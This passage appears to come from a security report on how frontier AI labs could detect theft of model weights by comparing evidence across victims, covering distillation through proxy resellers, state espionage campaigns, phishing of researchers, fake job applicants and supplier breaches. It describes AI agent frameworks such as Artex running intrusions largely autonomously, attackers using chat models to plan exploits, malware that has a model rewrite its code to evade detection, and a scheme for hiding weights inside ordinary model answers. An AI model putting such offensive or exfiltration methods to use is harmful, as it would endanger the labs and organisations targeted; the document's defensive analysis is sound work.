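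Several kinds of trace recurred across the labs. The companies bought access through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that pass customers' requests on to American models and hide their origin. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which summarises the advisory, reports that the companies also ran pools of accounts with similar registration and payment details. They sent requests for several labs' models through one central routing system. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' other warning signs, including accounts that run around the clock without the pauses a human would take, new subscriptions that reach maximum usage almost at once, and sudden changes in identifying metadata.

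These traces differ in how much they prove. A payment card that appears at two labs is strong evidence of one customer. A transfer station's network address is much weaker evidence, because everyone who buys there shares it. Anthropic found a single proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. The operators also automatically strip identifying details from requests before sending them. NSA, CISA and FBI nevertheless urged model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to correlate what they see, because the companies doing the distillation spread their activity across providers so that no single one notices. The labs have agreed to share data, but SecureWorld points out that the agencies did not specify who would convene the wider exchange or what legal protection its members would have.

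Almost every probability in the estimate is high for distillation. A lab can log every query, so it has a good chance of noticing the distiller and keeping a trace. If that chance is 0.5, the match probability 0.8 and the chance of sharing 0.5, each of four other labs has a 0.2 chance of supplying a useful trace. The chance that at least one of them does is 59%, compared with 3.9% in the earlier weight-theft example. These numbers are again illustrative, but the chance is almost certainly higher for distillation than for weight theft.

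### Why a distiller has to keep coming back

The overlap arises because distillers want many answers from several models. Labs limit how much one account can use, so collecting millions of answers requires many accounts, and these leave patterns. The models also have different strengths, and the agencies say the companies try to distil the best capabilities of each frontier model, which gives them a reason to target every lab. A thief who copies one lab's weights has a complete working model and doesn't need to attack another lab.

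Distillers also return when a lab releases a new model. When Anthropic launched a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new one within 24 hours. Someone stealing weights would also need to return for a newer model, but might decide that the risk is too great. A distiller risks little, because the proxy network replaces any account the lab bans. An intelligence service that loses its foothold in a lab may lose years of preparation, and can expect the lab to search for everything else it left behind.

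Google Threat Intelligence Group also concludes that for many AI technologies a conventional break-in is "no longer required", because an adversary can clone some of a model's abilities through legitimate access. If so, distillation might make attempts to steal weights less likely. It can't replace theft entirely, because it works only on models that outsiders can query. The House Homeland Security Committee mentions Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that the company judged too dangerous for general release. A state that wanted a model of that kind could not simply buy accounts to query it, so distillation may be least available for the models most worth stealing.

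The traces of distillation probably wouldn't often expose a weight thief. The distillers are commercial companies, while the thief would most likely be an intelligence service with its own staff and servers. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was likely aware of the distillation campaigns, but SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the government directed them. Unless the distillers and the thief shared some infrastructure, even thorough knowledge of MiniMax's account pools would not help investigators identify an intruder on a training cluster.

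One exception is the theft that Brown and colleagues modelled, in which the attacker hides weights inside ordinary answers to accounts that he controls. He needs up to 200,000 accounts, and the proxy market is an obvious place to get them in bulk. With 20,000, about the size of the network that Anthropic found, moving a GPT-4-sized model at thirty-twofold compression would take roughly five years if each account received only text, compared with 188 days for 200,000 accounts. Adding one image a day for each account would cut the five years to about 37 days. Such a thief would look much like a distiller, with pooled accounts running at steady volume, so a lab might ban his accounts for distillation. If it never examined the answers, it would not discover that they contained weights.

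### Intruders who leave different traces at each victim

Espionage groups know that investigators compare indicators, and some take care to leave few. Trend Micro's review of the first half of 2026 describes attackers who hide their control traffic, the commands to an implanted program and its replies, inside ordinary cloud services. If Alder's attacker did this, the engineer would find a colleague's laptop contacting a well-known file-sharing service every night at three. Alder could pass on the service's domain, but half of Birch's staff may use the service every day, so a search would return thousands of innocent connections. The attacker's account name would be a far better indicator, but encryption normally hides it from the victim's network logs, though the company that runs the service can see it.

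In September 2025 Google reported on BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a hidden program that gives an intruder remote access) that a group it linked to China had installed at American law firms, software providers and technology companies. Google had not seen the group reuse a control domain or a copy of the malware from one victim to another. The group favoured network appliances, such as the machines that handle remote connections, because these usually cannot run security software. The intruders stayed undetected for 393 days on average.

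Hashes and domains from one victim were therefore useless to the next. Google still recognised a single campaign because the copies of the program, though different, came from the same code base, and the intruders put them on the same kinds of machine and behaved in similar ways afterwards. Google released a scanner that looks for patterns in the program's code, which survive when the hash changes. The estimate considers campaigns that reuse everything and campaigns that reuse nothing, but this group reused its tool and tradecraft while changing its indicators.

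Common code and habits raise the estimate if victims save and share a copy of the program itself or a good description of what the intruder did. If these similarities gave the nine in ten campaigns that are careful a match probability of 0.05 instead of zero, the chance of a useful trace would rise from 9.1% to 19.3%.

The long dwell time makes the search at the robbed lab harder. If an intrusion lasted the average 393 days and the lab keeps its logs for twelve months, it would already have lost the logs from the first four weeks, which would show how the intruder got in. If the intruder copied the weights early and then waited for the next model, the evidence of theft may be gone too. A scanner might still find the program on an appliance. The 393-day average covers only intrusions that were eventually found, so it sets no upper limit on how long those still running have lasted.

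BRICKSTORM is only a partial guide to what a weight theft would look like. The group behind it used a new domain and a new copy of its malware for each law firm, and it would almost certainly do at least as much for a frontier lab. But it evidently did not think it worthwhile to write a new backdoor for each victim, and nobody outside the group knows whether it would do so to steal weights.

Some thefts involve no malware. Linwei Ding was a software engineer at Google. According to US prosecutors, he copied over a thousand confidential files to a personal account from May 2022 onwards while he was involved with two Chinese technology companies. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The files described the chips and software of Google's AI data centres, not model weights, but an employee with access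 to weights could try something similar.

Google was the only victim of Ding's theft. It left no domain or program that another company could have found, and the decisive evidence was in Google's own records of his uploads. By the prosecutors' account, Google searched those records only after learning that he had presented himself at an investor event in Beijing as the head of a start-up there. That outside information helped, but it did not come from another victim. If 30% of weight thefts were of this kind, the 9.1% chance of a useful trace would fall to 6.4%, because comparing evidence between labs would not help in those cases. However, a state that recruits insiders may approach employees at more than one lab, which would leave evidence to compare.

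### Artex and the effect of AI-run attacks

On 4 December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI-powered tool called Artex to breach several US government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. A Chinese engineer had released Artex that summer to help organisations test their own defences. Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) carries Reuters' account of the report.

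Artex is a harness, software that surrounds a language model and gives it tools. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, it includes a command shell, a shared record of what its agents have discovered, and a planner that divides an intrusion into tasks. A human picks the targets and steps in at certain points, and the agents do most of the rest.

The best-documented campaign is by a Chinese espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda. Over eleven days from 17 October, the group used a single Artex controller against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telephone companies, and American semiconductor and defence firms. CrowdStrike's own report confirmed activity after a break-in at nine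 organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) relays a higher count of about 140, which also includes cases where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the intrusion succeeded.

Tools like this could make comparing evidence between victims much more useful. One controller attacked all 200 targets, so its address links them. The group also installed the same backdoor, BloodAlchemy, at the organisations where CrowdStrike confirmed its activity. Artex leaves its own traces too, and National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* lists some that CrowdStrike advises defenders to hunt for, such as cloud roles whose names begin with "artx" and a particular folder on Windows machines. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) adds that these tools don't change the attackers' techniques or the flaws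 they exploit. They increase the speed and scale of attacks, and when there are more victims, more people have a chance to notice the attacker.

Speed also makes an attacker noisier. A senior CrowdStrike employee told the news site CyberScoop that a person at a keyboard typically managed up to 40 commands an hour, while an attacker with Artex could exceed 1,500. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), expects fast-moving agents to blunder into decoys, which are fake systems that defenders set up to catch intruders. Amazon's decoys recorded Artex agents in October and early November. Because a decoy has no legitimate users, it can detect nearly every visitor and keep a record of the visit. Adding decoys is one of the few ways defenders can increase the number of targets that reliably detect attacks without having to persuade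 anyone to report.

Attackers also make mistakes with the controllers. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* cites an FBI alert saying that researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex consoles exposed to the public internet by early November. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which Vapor Panda's operator gives the agents instructions in Chinese. An investigator who obtains records like these may learn about many targets at once, including ones that noticed nothing, without relying on two victims happening to keep matching traces.

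But the same tools could also reduce what victims have in common. When one route into a network failed, Vapor Panda's agents tried another, and CISA reports that attackers in general pursue a wider variety of paths. Two break-ins differed so much that a detailed account of one would be little help in finding the other. At a pharmaceutical company, an agent combined two flaws in the handling of login messages to reach the firm's cloud accounts. At a Greek government body, the operator supplied a copy of the organisation's own mail directory from 2022, and the agent used keys in it to forge an administrator's credentials.

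Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, explains why this may become the normal pattern. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets and used uniform automated scanning on everyone else. AI agents can study any organisation's custom software, forgotten subdomains and old code, so tailoring an operation to one victim would take little effort. This changes less for frontier labs, which could always expect tailored attacks, than for their contractors and other surrounding targets. Attackers might previously have used their ordinary tools on those targets, leaving traces that matched those from other attacks.

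AI can also vary the malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a program, HONESTCUE, that uses Gemini to write part of its code during the attack. It runs that part in memory, which leaves no file on disk whose hash defenders could share. Google thought the program was an experiment by one person or a small group with modest skills, so a capable state could presumably do better.

Finding Artex also doesn't identify the attacker, because several use it. Microsoft found a different China-linked group, Storm-0940, using the tool, CrowdStrike traced attacks on South Korean financial institutions to what was probably an individual in China, and Google saw extortion gangs using it. The developer withdrew the code in October, but copies and a commercial edition still circulate. A lab that found the telltale folder on a server would know only that somebody had attacked it with a popular tool,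 and anyone with the source code can rename the folder in a minute. Linking the attack to Vapor Panda would require the controller's address or the BloodAlchemy backdoor.

The evidence so far suggests that attackers reuse the parts an operator sets up once more than the parts the agents work out for each victim. One example is a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, which Kaspersky described in November. Its operators used another framework, CyberStrikeAI. The language model ran on the attackers' server and composed the commands, while the program on the victim's machine contained no AI and only carried them out. The commands can therefore differ for each victim even when the program and the server stay the same. This makes the implanted program and its control address more useful to share, for raising the match probability, than a record of how the intruder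 got in.

This applies to a theft of weights only if the thief would use such a tool. For now, these frameworks "trade stealth for speed", according to Help Net Security, and someone planning to stay inside a lab for months would want stealth more than speed. However, the networks in the *New York Times* report, which the CIA and the FBI use, are about as valuable to a foreign intelligence service as any target can be. If Chinese state hackers did attack them with a tool that anyone could download, then attackers do not always build a custom operation for a valuable target. Dakota Cary of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the newspaper that China's security services are often among the first to adopt a better hacking tool, including against well-defended targets.

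That would only weakly support a rate of reuse higher than one campaign in ten. Officials only suspected the connection, and according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*, it was unclear how serious the breaches were or whether they differed from the opportunistic probing of earlier years. Artex typically bombards its targets with attacks on known flaws that they have not yet patched. A state can do that to the CIA and still keep its best tools for a more important operation. Investigators would also be more likely to notice the more conspicuous attacks, so the public evidence will tend to overstate how much states reuse their tools.

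The attacker's choice of language model also determines who else can see the attack. GTG-1002 ran its 2025 campaign through Claude, which did 80% to 90% of the work according to Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks*, so Anthropic could link the victims even if none of them had noticed anything. Vapor Panda ran Artex mainly on DeepSeek, and the FBI found that Chinese models were the most common choice among Artex users generally. An American lab can't see those requests. If the attacker runs a downloaded model on his own hardware, no outside provider can see the requests either, and investigators have only the evidence from the victims, the decoys and the attacker's mistakes.

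## Researchers, recruiters and job applicants as shared targets

Attackers trying to get into a lab often write to a person first, and the most useful targets tend to have connections with several labs. AI researchers change employers, sometimes joining a direct competitor. They also write papers with people elsewhere and meet at the same few conferences. Suppose an attacker breaks into the personal email of a Birch researcher in January, and she joins another lab in June. She keeps the address and probably her home laptop, so the attacker's access moves with her. One intrusion now connects both labs, although nobody has attacked the second lab's network.

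An attacker who gets into a researcher's mailbox can see whom she works with and on what. He can then send each of her co-authors a believable message in her name. If they work at four labs, all four will receive messages from the same sender and domain, perhaps with the same file. Building a believable identity takes some work, so he has a reason to reuse it.

Labs can see very little of this. A lab can search its own mail servers for a sender's address in minutes, but only the employee or the mail provider can search a personal account. For personal accounts, the lab's chance of holding and searching the right records (*r*) is therefore close to zero unless the employee helps. A large mail provider can compare millions of private mailboxes and may notice a pattern that no lab could.

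The attacker doesn't have to approach people at several labs, though. A state that wants one lab's weights could write to six engineers there and nobody else.

### SweetSpecter and its earlier victims

In May 2024, someone posing as a ChatGPT user sent emails asking for help with a fault and attached a file called "some problems.zip". Proofpoint, a security company that filters email for other organisations, reported in its *Security Brief* that there were fewer than ten targets. All of them appeared to have a direct connection to a single leading American AI organisation. OpenAI confirmed in *SweetSpecter* (2024) that the group behind the emails had written to its employees, and described the group as a suspected China-based adversary.

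The attachment contained a shortcut file. Anyone who opened it would see a document listing supposed ChatGPT error messages while a program called SugarGh0st installed itself in the background. SugarGh0st lets an intruder record keystrokes, take screenshots and copy files. Cisco's research arm, Talos, had first described it in November 2023. It is a modified version of Gh0st RAT, an old and widely available tool that Chinese-speaking attackers typically use.

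Proofpoint found several links between the emails and earlier attacks, and they differ a good deal in strength.

| Trace | What it matched | How much it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut file | Nearly identical to the files Talos had published, including leftover metadata and forged timestamps | A lot, although someone could have copied the published files |
| SugarGh0st program | The same keystroke recording, signals to its server and method of sending out data | Something, but several groups may have the program |
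| Control domain | Briefly shared a server address with a domain from an earlier campaign | A lot, if few other customers used that server |
| Hosting network | All the group's known servers appeared to be on one network | Little by itself, because other customers use the network too |
| Library file | The same hash had appeared in other attacks | Almost nothing, since Proofpoint warned that other attackers use the file |

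The group had changed its control domain, so an organisation that searched only for the old one would have found nothing. The two domains shared an address only briefly, and investigators could connect them only because somebody had recorded which domains pointed to which addresses at the time. The forged timestamps were a more durable trace, because the attackers had evidently built the new shortcut from the same template and left its oddities in place.

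Since November 2023 Proofpoint had seen only a handful of SugarGh0st campaigns. Their targets included an American telecommunications company, an international media organisation and a South Asian government organisation, none of them an AI lab. If OpenAI had compared evidence only with Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, there might have been nothing to compare. The match came from attacks on a telecommunications company and a government organisation, which supports the earlier suggestion that a lab's most useful partners may be outside AI.

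OpenAI then received a tip from what it calls a credible source, whose security team had seen the emails. It does not name the source, but it credits Proofpoint for its image of one of the emails. Proofpoint thanked a security team at Yahoo for help with the investigation. A security firm that watches many organisations' mail can notice an attack, keep a trace and alert OpenAI on their behalf, so the telephone company did not have to do any of this itself. For targets that such a firm protects, the chances of noticing the intruder (*d*) and of passing a trace on (*s*) are probably higher than for the freelance researcher in the estimate.

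After the tip, OpenAI contacted the employees it believed the group had targeted. It found that its existing controls had kept the emails out of corporate accounts. But the group had also written to personal accounts, which OpenAI's filters do not protect. An employee who opened the attachment at home might have infected a computer that OpenAI could not examine without permission.

OpenAI also examined the infrastructure behind the campaign and found that a group of ChatGPT accounts was using it. Their users asked how to find systems with a well-known flaw in Log4j, a common piece of logging software, and how to exploit a large carmaker's infrastructure. They also asked which themes would interest government employees and what to name an attachment to get it past a filter. Few victims can look up their attacker's questions this way. The questions also pointed to other possible targets, such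 as the carmaker, whose records might contain further traces.

Nearly every step of the comparison worked in this case, but the case was easy because the group used a tool that researchers had already described and wrote to a company with good email filters. Apparently, no one broke into OpenAI's network or stole anything from it. Proofpoint thought the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, which could include weights but could also mean research plans or source code.

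The case is still useful evidence that attackers reuse tools. The group targeted fewer than ten people at one AI company, yet sent them a program it had already used on other targets. Proofpoint similarly concluded that operators of highly targeted campaigns may rely on commodity tools to get in. However, investigators recognised the campaign because it used an old tool, so the case can't show how often attackers reuse tools against labs.

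The strongest links in this case may also become rarer, because Anthropic (2026) warns that attackers' use of AI threatens detection based on a tool's fixed features. A language model could rebuild the shortcut file for each campaign, although the shared server would remain.

### TA419 and the people around AI policy

A second Chinese-aligned group targeted people less closely connected to model weights. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), which calls the group TA419, is the first public account of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*. From 8 July 2026, TA419 emailed American experts on AI policy, impersonating first Lynne Parker, a former deputy head of the White House science office, and then Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist. Some emails invited the recipient to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" that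 did not exist.

Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets at a handful of organisations, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. In a separate email in February, the group had posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think tank analyst for feedback on the military use of Claude.

Proofpoint declined to name the targets, but *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) describes recipients at universities, think tanks and law firms, so its headline appears to overstate the targeting of AI firms. Proofpoint told Reuters that the choice of targets suggested "an intelligence interest in U.S. policymaking rather than technology theft alone". That doesn't rule out theft, but an expert on export controls has no access to model weights. ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* quotes a Proofpoint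 analyst who saw the campaign as an extension of the group's existing interest in defence and foreign policy. The case is therefore much better evidence of how spies approach the people around the labs than of any attempt to steal weights.

Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) describes the stages of the approach. The first email contained no malicious link. If the target replied, the group sent a shortened link that led, through a domain it controlled, to an imitation of Microsoft's file-sharing service OneDrive. Clicking on a document there opened what looked like a new browser window asking for a password, but was actually part of the page. The page passed whatever the target typed to Microsoft, so the password and the one-time code both worked. The attackers aimed to keep the session cookie, data showing that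 a user has already signed in, and use it to open the account.

The further a target goes through these stages, the more indicators they can contribute to a comparison, so the most cautious targets have the fewest. Someone who ignores the first email has a borrowed name, a subject line and a sender's address. Targets receive the link only if they reply, and they see the fake login page only if they follow the link.

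Some of the indicators are also weak. TA419 usually registers its domains through NameSilo and hides its servers behind Cloudflare, and both companies have many legitimate customers. Its fake browser window came from Frameless BitB, a publicly available tool. The group's own addition to that tool is more distinctive. It reports the victim's progress to the attackers and accepts Microsoft's offer to keep the user signed in. Victims' sign-in records might also help, since the login reaches Microsoft through the attackers' equipment. If that equipment used the same IP address for several victims, their employers could match it across their records without having seen the fake page.

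Alex Engler, a former White House official who runs a technology policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told Reuters that the email from "Parker" felt "slightly, nebulously off". He checked with others in the field and realised that an impostor had written it. Parker herself knew of two people who had received suspicious messages in her name.

This was an informal comparison between victims that needed no hashes or domain records. With fewer than ten targets, one person who noticed is more than 10% of them. The estimated 5% chance that a surrounding target would notice an attack and keep a trace may be too pessimistic for people who work in a small field and know one another. But Engler noticed an odd email before it had done any harm, and he might have had much more trouble noticing someone who was already reading his mail.

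When recipients check with the supposed sender, that one person also receives all their reports. If the analyst who received the February email had asked Anthropic whether its employee had really written it, Anthropic would have learned of the group without being a target itself. A lab whose employee is impersonated can learn of the campaign this way if a target asks and the employee tells the security team.

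However, a borrowed identity is poor evidence of who sent an email. In July and August 2025, another Chinese-aligned group, TA415, posed as the chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party and as the US-China Business Council, according to The Hacker News (2025). If two labs both received invitations from fake officials, they would have reason to compare the emails, but they would need to find a shared domain or file before blaming one actor.

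The campaign may not have succeeded against anyone. RBC-Ukraine's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic*, citing Proofpoint, reports no confirmed break-in or leak. The article deserves some caution because it also mentions a malicious document that the other accounts of the campaign don't mention.

### Personas and domains used again

The most detailed evidence that attackers reuse the same approaches on different people comes from outside AI. In *Tall Tales*, Brown, Scott and colleagues (2026) investigated two Chinese-aligned groups for the Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto. One group, which they call GLITTER CARP, tried to steal passwords from Uyghur, Tibetan, Taiwanese and Hong Kong activists and from journalists who cover them. Starting from emails to one Uyghur-Canadian activist, Mehmet Tohti, the investigators found more than a hundred domains and dozens of targets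 over nine months. The group often used the same domains and borrowed identities on several targets.

Many of its emails contained an invisible image that let the attackers see when someone had opened the message. In case anyone visited the domains that hosted these images, almost all of them showed the same harmless-looking page, a Spanish cocktail recipe copied from a real blog. A recipe like this can be a better trace than a domain name, because the group could register a new domain in minutes, but an investigator could still recognise it if it showed the same recipe.

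Personas also recurred. "Amelia Chavez", a researcher who does not seem to exist, sent nearly identical messages with links to a backdoor to the World Uyghur Congress and a Tibetan activist. The security company Volexity saw the same email address used to target people in North America, Asia and Europe, and Proofpoint saw a very similar address in emails to people in Taiwan's semiconductor industry. A chip engineer and a Tibetan activist would have had little reason to talk to each other, even though both had received emails that fit the same pattern.

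The Citizen Lab researchers also matched GLITTER CARP's infrastructure to a group that Proofpoint calls UNK_SparkyCarp, which had targeted Taiwan's chip industry in November 2024 and March 2025. They had medium confidence that a private contractor was working for several state clients. If so, the contractor's traces would help defenders connect victims that seem unrelated, and the match probability *q* in the estimate could be high even between a frontier lab and an activist group.

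It is less clear that *q* would be high for a theft of weights. The researchers thought that GLITTER CARP probably only gained access to email accounts, and that other groups did the surveillance and harassment. They also noticed "Chavez" emails, which they attribute to a separate group, sent to the same organisations as GLITTER CARP's login pages. A state could divide an attack on a lab in the same way. A contractor might steal a researcher's mailbox using its usual domains, and an intelligence service might then use the contents to enter the lab with its own tools. The contractor's other victims could help the lab recognise that the mailbox was stolen, but the traces they hold would not match anything on the training cluster.

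GLITTER CARP is probably not TA419. Proofpoint had already publicly described GLITTER CARP, which it calls UNK_SparkyCarp, before it published the first report on TA419. GLITTER CARP registered most of its domains through Namecheap and mainly sought Google accounts, whereas TA419 uses NameSilo and imitates Microsoft's login. A group can change its registrar, so these differences are not conclusive, but nothing in the Citizen Lab's findings points to a common actor.

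The second group in *Tall Tales*, SEQUIN CARP, also differs from TA419. It tried to trick journalists into authorising an app that could read their mail. Such an app can keep its access after the user changes the password. The group's main known target was Scilla Alecci, who had coordinated an investigation of China's treatment of critics abroad. The investigators searched for an unusual pattern from the web address she received in VirusTotal, a database to which anyone can submit suspicious files and links. They found a second journalist, a defence reporter who had not worked on Alecci's investigation. The link he had been sent no longer worked, so they connected the two cases by the similar address and the attackers' similar mistakes.

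People outside large organisations who receive a strange link may not know which company or agency would want it, which lowers *s*. VirusTotal solved this problem by letting them submit the link to a public database, where an investigator can find it months later. Attackers can search such databases too, which is one reason for a lab to share its own discoveries more discreetly.

### Recruiters and applicants

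An attacker can use a job offer as a pretext to contact an engineer at any lab. If the recruiter's file behaves strangely, the engineer has a reason not to tell her employer, because she would have to admit that she was looking for another job. Both *d* and *s* are therefore likely to be lower for fake recruiters than for fake policy committees.

In 2023 the Slovak security company ESET described an attack of this kind on a Spanish aerospace company. Members of Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, posed on LinkedIn as a recruiter for Meta and sent an employee two coding tests. The employee ran them on a company computer, unknowingly installing the group's malware. Coding tests are also a normal part of applying to an AI lab, so an engineer there might have no reason to suspect one. SweetSpecter may have considered a similar approach, because one of its ChatGPT accounts supplied a recruitment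 message and asked for variations. Varying the text makes messages harder to match between recipients, but the recruiter's profile, the coding test and the server behind it may still be reused.

Attackers can also pose as job applicants. North Korean workers have taken remote jobs at Western companies under false identities, mainly to earn money for the state. In the best-documented case, an American court sentenced Christina Chapman in July 2025 to eight and a half years in prison. According to US prosecutors, she helped such workers use stolen identities to get jobs at more than 300 American companies. She kept the companies' laptops at her home in Arizona so that the workers appeared to be in the United States, and received some of their wages through her own bank accounts.

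One house thus connected more than 300 employers, most of which could presumably have found the others by comparing delivery addresses. The traces of this kind of fraud are unusual because many are in personnel and payroll records rather than network logs.

| Trace | Why it may recur | What limits its use |
|---|---|---|
| Identity documents | A worker uses one stolen identity for several applications | The real owner is innocent and may be looking for work too |
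| Face and voice | One person attends interviews under several names | Employers may keep no recording, and software can alter a face |
| Devices | Several companies send laptops to one address | Each company sees only its own delivery |
| Payment routes | Wages for several names end up in one account | Banks and payroll firms can see this more easily than employers |

An employer may have no reason to investigate a worker who does the job well. The security training company KnowBe4 discovered in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean worker, but only because his new computer started loading malware as soon as he received it. A more patient worker might have stayed for months. AI companies can sometimes also see attackers using their models, as OpenAI did with SweetSpecter. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to win and keep jobs at large American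 technology companies.

None of these cases involved a fraudulent worker known to have been at a frontier lab, although prosecutors did not name the companies in Chapman's case. The pattern also fits a scheme to collect wages better than one to steal model weights. Someone who wants many salaries has to apply to many employers, and the repeated applications make the scheme visible. A state that wanted weights could prepare one applicant with a clean identity and send that person to one lab. Other employers would then have as little evidence to compare as they had in the case of Linwei Ding at Google.

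Such a careful applicant might still try several labs, because any one of them might reject the application. Four rejected applications would leave four sets of documents and perhaps four recorded interviews. But labs have good reasons not to exchange these. Nearly all applicants are honest, privacy law limits what an employer can do with their details, and a false match could end someone's career. So *s* may be lowest for the traces that best identify a person.

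A trusted body that vetted applicants for several labs could make the comparison without giving each lab the others' files. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, include personnel vetting adapted to sensitive AI work among their proposals for cooperation between labs and government. The experts they consulted ranked better sharing of information and incidents as the second most important AI security priority. *AI Security Priorities* discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, but the vetting proposal has little obvious connection with what those companies sell.

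### From an approach to a theft

Evidence from people who were targeted can lead investigators to a serious intrusion. In March 2026 Cisco Talos was investigating malicious emails to Taiwan's academic, think tank and civil society policy community. Greig reports that the investigation led to a much larger campaign, which affected or targeted 16 organisations in eight Asian countries and compromised about 350 machines, including some that belonged to governments. The attackers used the same backdoor, Antino, against various targets, so what Talos learned from the emails also helped it recognise break-ins elsewhere.

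A weight thief might change tools during the attack, so a trace that matches an email or login page he used on the lab's staff may not match any program or server he used once inside. Suppose the same attacker also approaches ten people outside the lab, and each has a 0.2 chance of noticing and keeping a trace, then a 0.5 chance of passing it on. The 0.2 chance reflects how quickly Engler and his colleagues recognised the fake emails. The table gives the chance that at least one useful trace arrives for illustrative values of *q*, before applying *r* and *e*.

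| What the trace has to match | q | Targets independent | One decision per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email or login page used on the lab's staff | 0.5 | 40.1% | 32.6% |
| Program or server used inside the lab | 0.05 | 4.9% | 3.3% |

The lab is about eight to ten times as likely to learn that the attacker wrote to its staff as to receive a trace of the intruder's tools. This difference comes entirely from *q*, so it depends on how often an attacker changes tools between the approach and the intrusion. Nobody outside the attacking groups has good figures for that.

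A matching email can still start a successful search, because it gives the lab a name and a date. The lab can check whether the employee replied, whether somebody then signed in to her account from an unfamiliar address, and which systems that person opened next. If the records are complete, they could lead the lab to the weight files even though the intruder's tools match nothing at any other victim. If the lab could trace the intruder this way in one case in five, a 40.1% chance of a matching email would become an 8% chance of finding the intruder. That is better than the 4.9% chance from matching tools, but the lab would still have to show that the intruder took the weights.

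The trail of evidence breaks if the employee received the email in a personal account, if the attacker waited until the sign-in records had expired, or if the attacker used the employee's mailbox only to learn which colleague to deceive next. A lab can reduce the first problem by asking staff to report suspicious messages they receive in private accounts, including those from recruiters, and by promising not to ask why they were talking to a recruiter.

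None of the publicly described attempts to target people around the labs came close to reaching the weights. OpenAI's filters blocked SweetSpecter's emails to its corporate accounts, and TA419's targets worked on policy. This may mean attackers rarely get further this way, but a successful attempt would look to the lab like an ordinary employee signing in. An attacker whose emails fail can also try a company that has legitimate access to the lab's systems.

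## Contractors, software and cloud providers that several labs share

Frontier labs hire experts through the same few firms, pay the same small companies to test their models, build on the same free software and rent computers from the same cloud providers. An attacker who breaks into one of these suppliers may reach several labs at once, and each may then hold a trace of the attack that the others can use.

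For each main kind of supplier, the table lists who would probably notice an intruder first and what evidence might appear at more than one lab.

| Supplier | Who would probably notice first | What could recur at several labs |
|---|---|---|
| Data-labelling and hiring firms, which find people to write and grade training examples | The firm | A contractor's account or laptop that signs in to several labs' projects |
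| Outside evaluators, which test models for dangerous abilities | The evaluator, or a lab that reads the test records | A login to the test environment, or a server that the environment contacts |
| Open-source packages, free components that programmers build into their own software | Any user, or the registry that distributes the package | The same file, version number and control domain |
| Model-hosting sites such as Hugging Face, from which anyone can download models and datasets | The site | A stolen access key, or an altered file that several labs downloaded |
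| Analytics services, which record how visitors use a website | The service | Phishing messages to people listed in the stolen data |
| Rented cloud and data centres | The provider for sign-ins and storage, the lab for its own programs | An internet address or stolen key that somebody used on several customers' accounts |

Of these suppliers, only the cloud provider normally stores a closed model's weights. The others hold data, passwords or limited access, which an attacker would still have to use to reach the weights.

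### The Mixpanel breach

Mixpanel, an analytics company, recorded how people used the website where OpenAI's business customers manage their accounts. According to Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident*, the company detected a smishing campaign (phishing by text message) on 8 November 2025. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) adds that Mixpanel learned the next day that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset.

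The dataset contained names, email addresses, rough locations, browser details and account or organisation IDs. It held no passwords, payment details, conversations or API keys (the codes that let a customer's program call a model). Mixpanel gave OpenAI a copy on 25 November, 16 days after learning of the export, and OpenAI told the public the following day. In December OpenAI said the data also covered some ChatGPT users. OpenAI has stopped using Mixpanel.

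Neither company blamed a state. breached.company, a weak source, names ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money for it.

OpenAI is the only frontier lab publicly known to have lost data in the Mixpanel breach, but other Mixpanel customers were also affected and could have compared what they found. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* reports that Mixpanel blocked the attackers' internet addresses but published no technical details. Unless Mixpanel shared the addresses privately, its customers could not search their own logs for them.

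Even with the addresses, OpenAI might have found nothing, because a breach at a supplier leaves traces at the lab only if the attacker goes on to use what he took. This attacker took the data from Mixpanel's systems, and OpenAI found no sign that he had touched anything else. OpenAI warned that he might use the data for phishing, but most of the people in the dataset were customers who pay to use the models. Customers can't open the weight files, so phishing them would be unlikely to lead to the weights.

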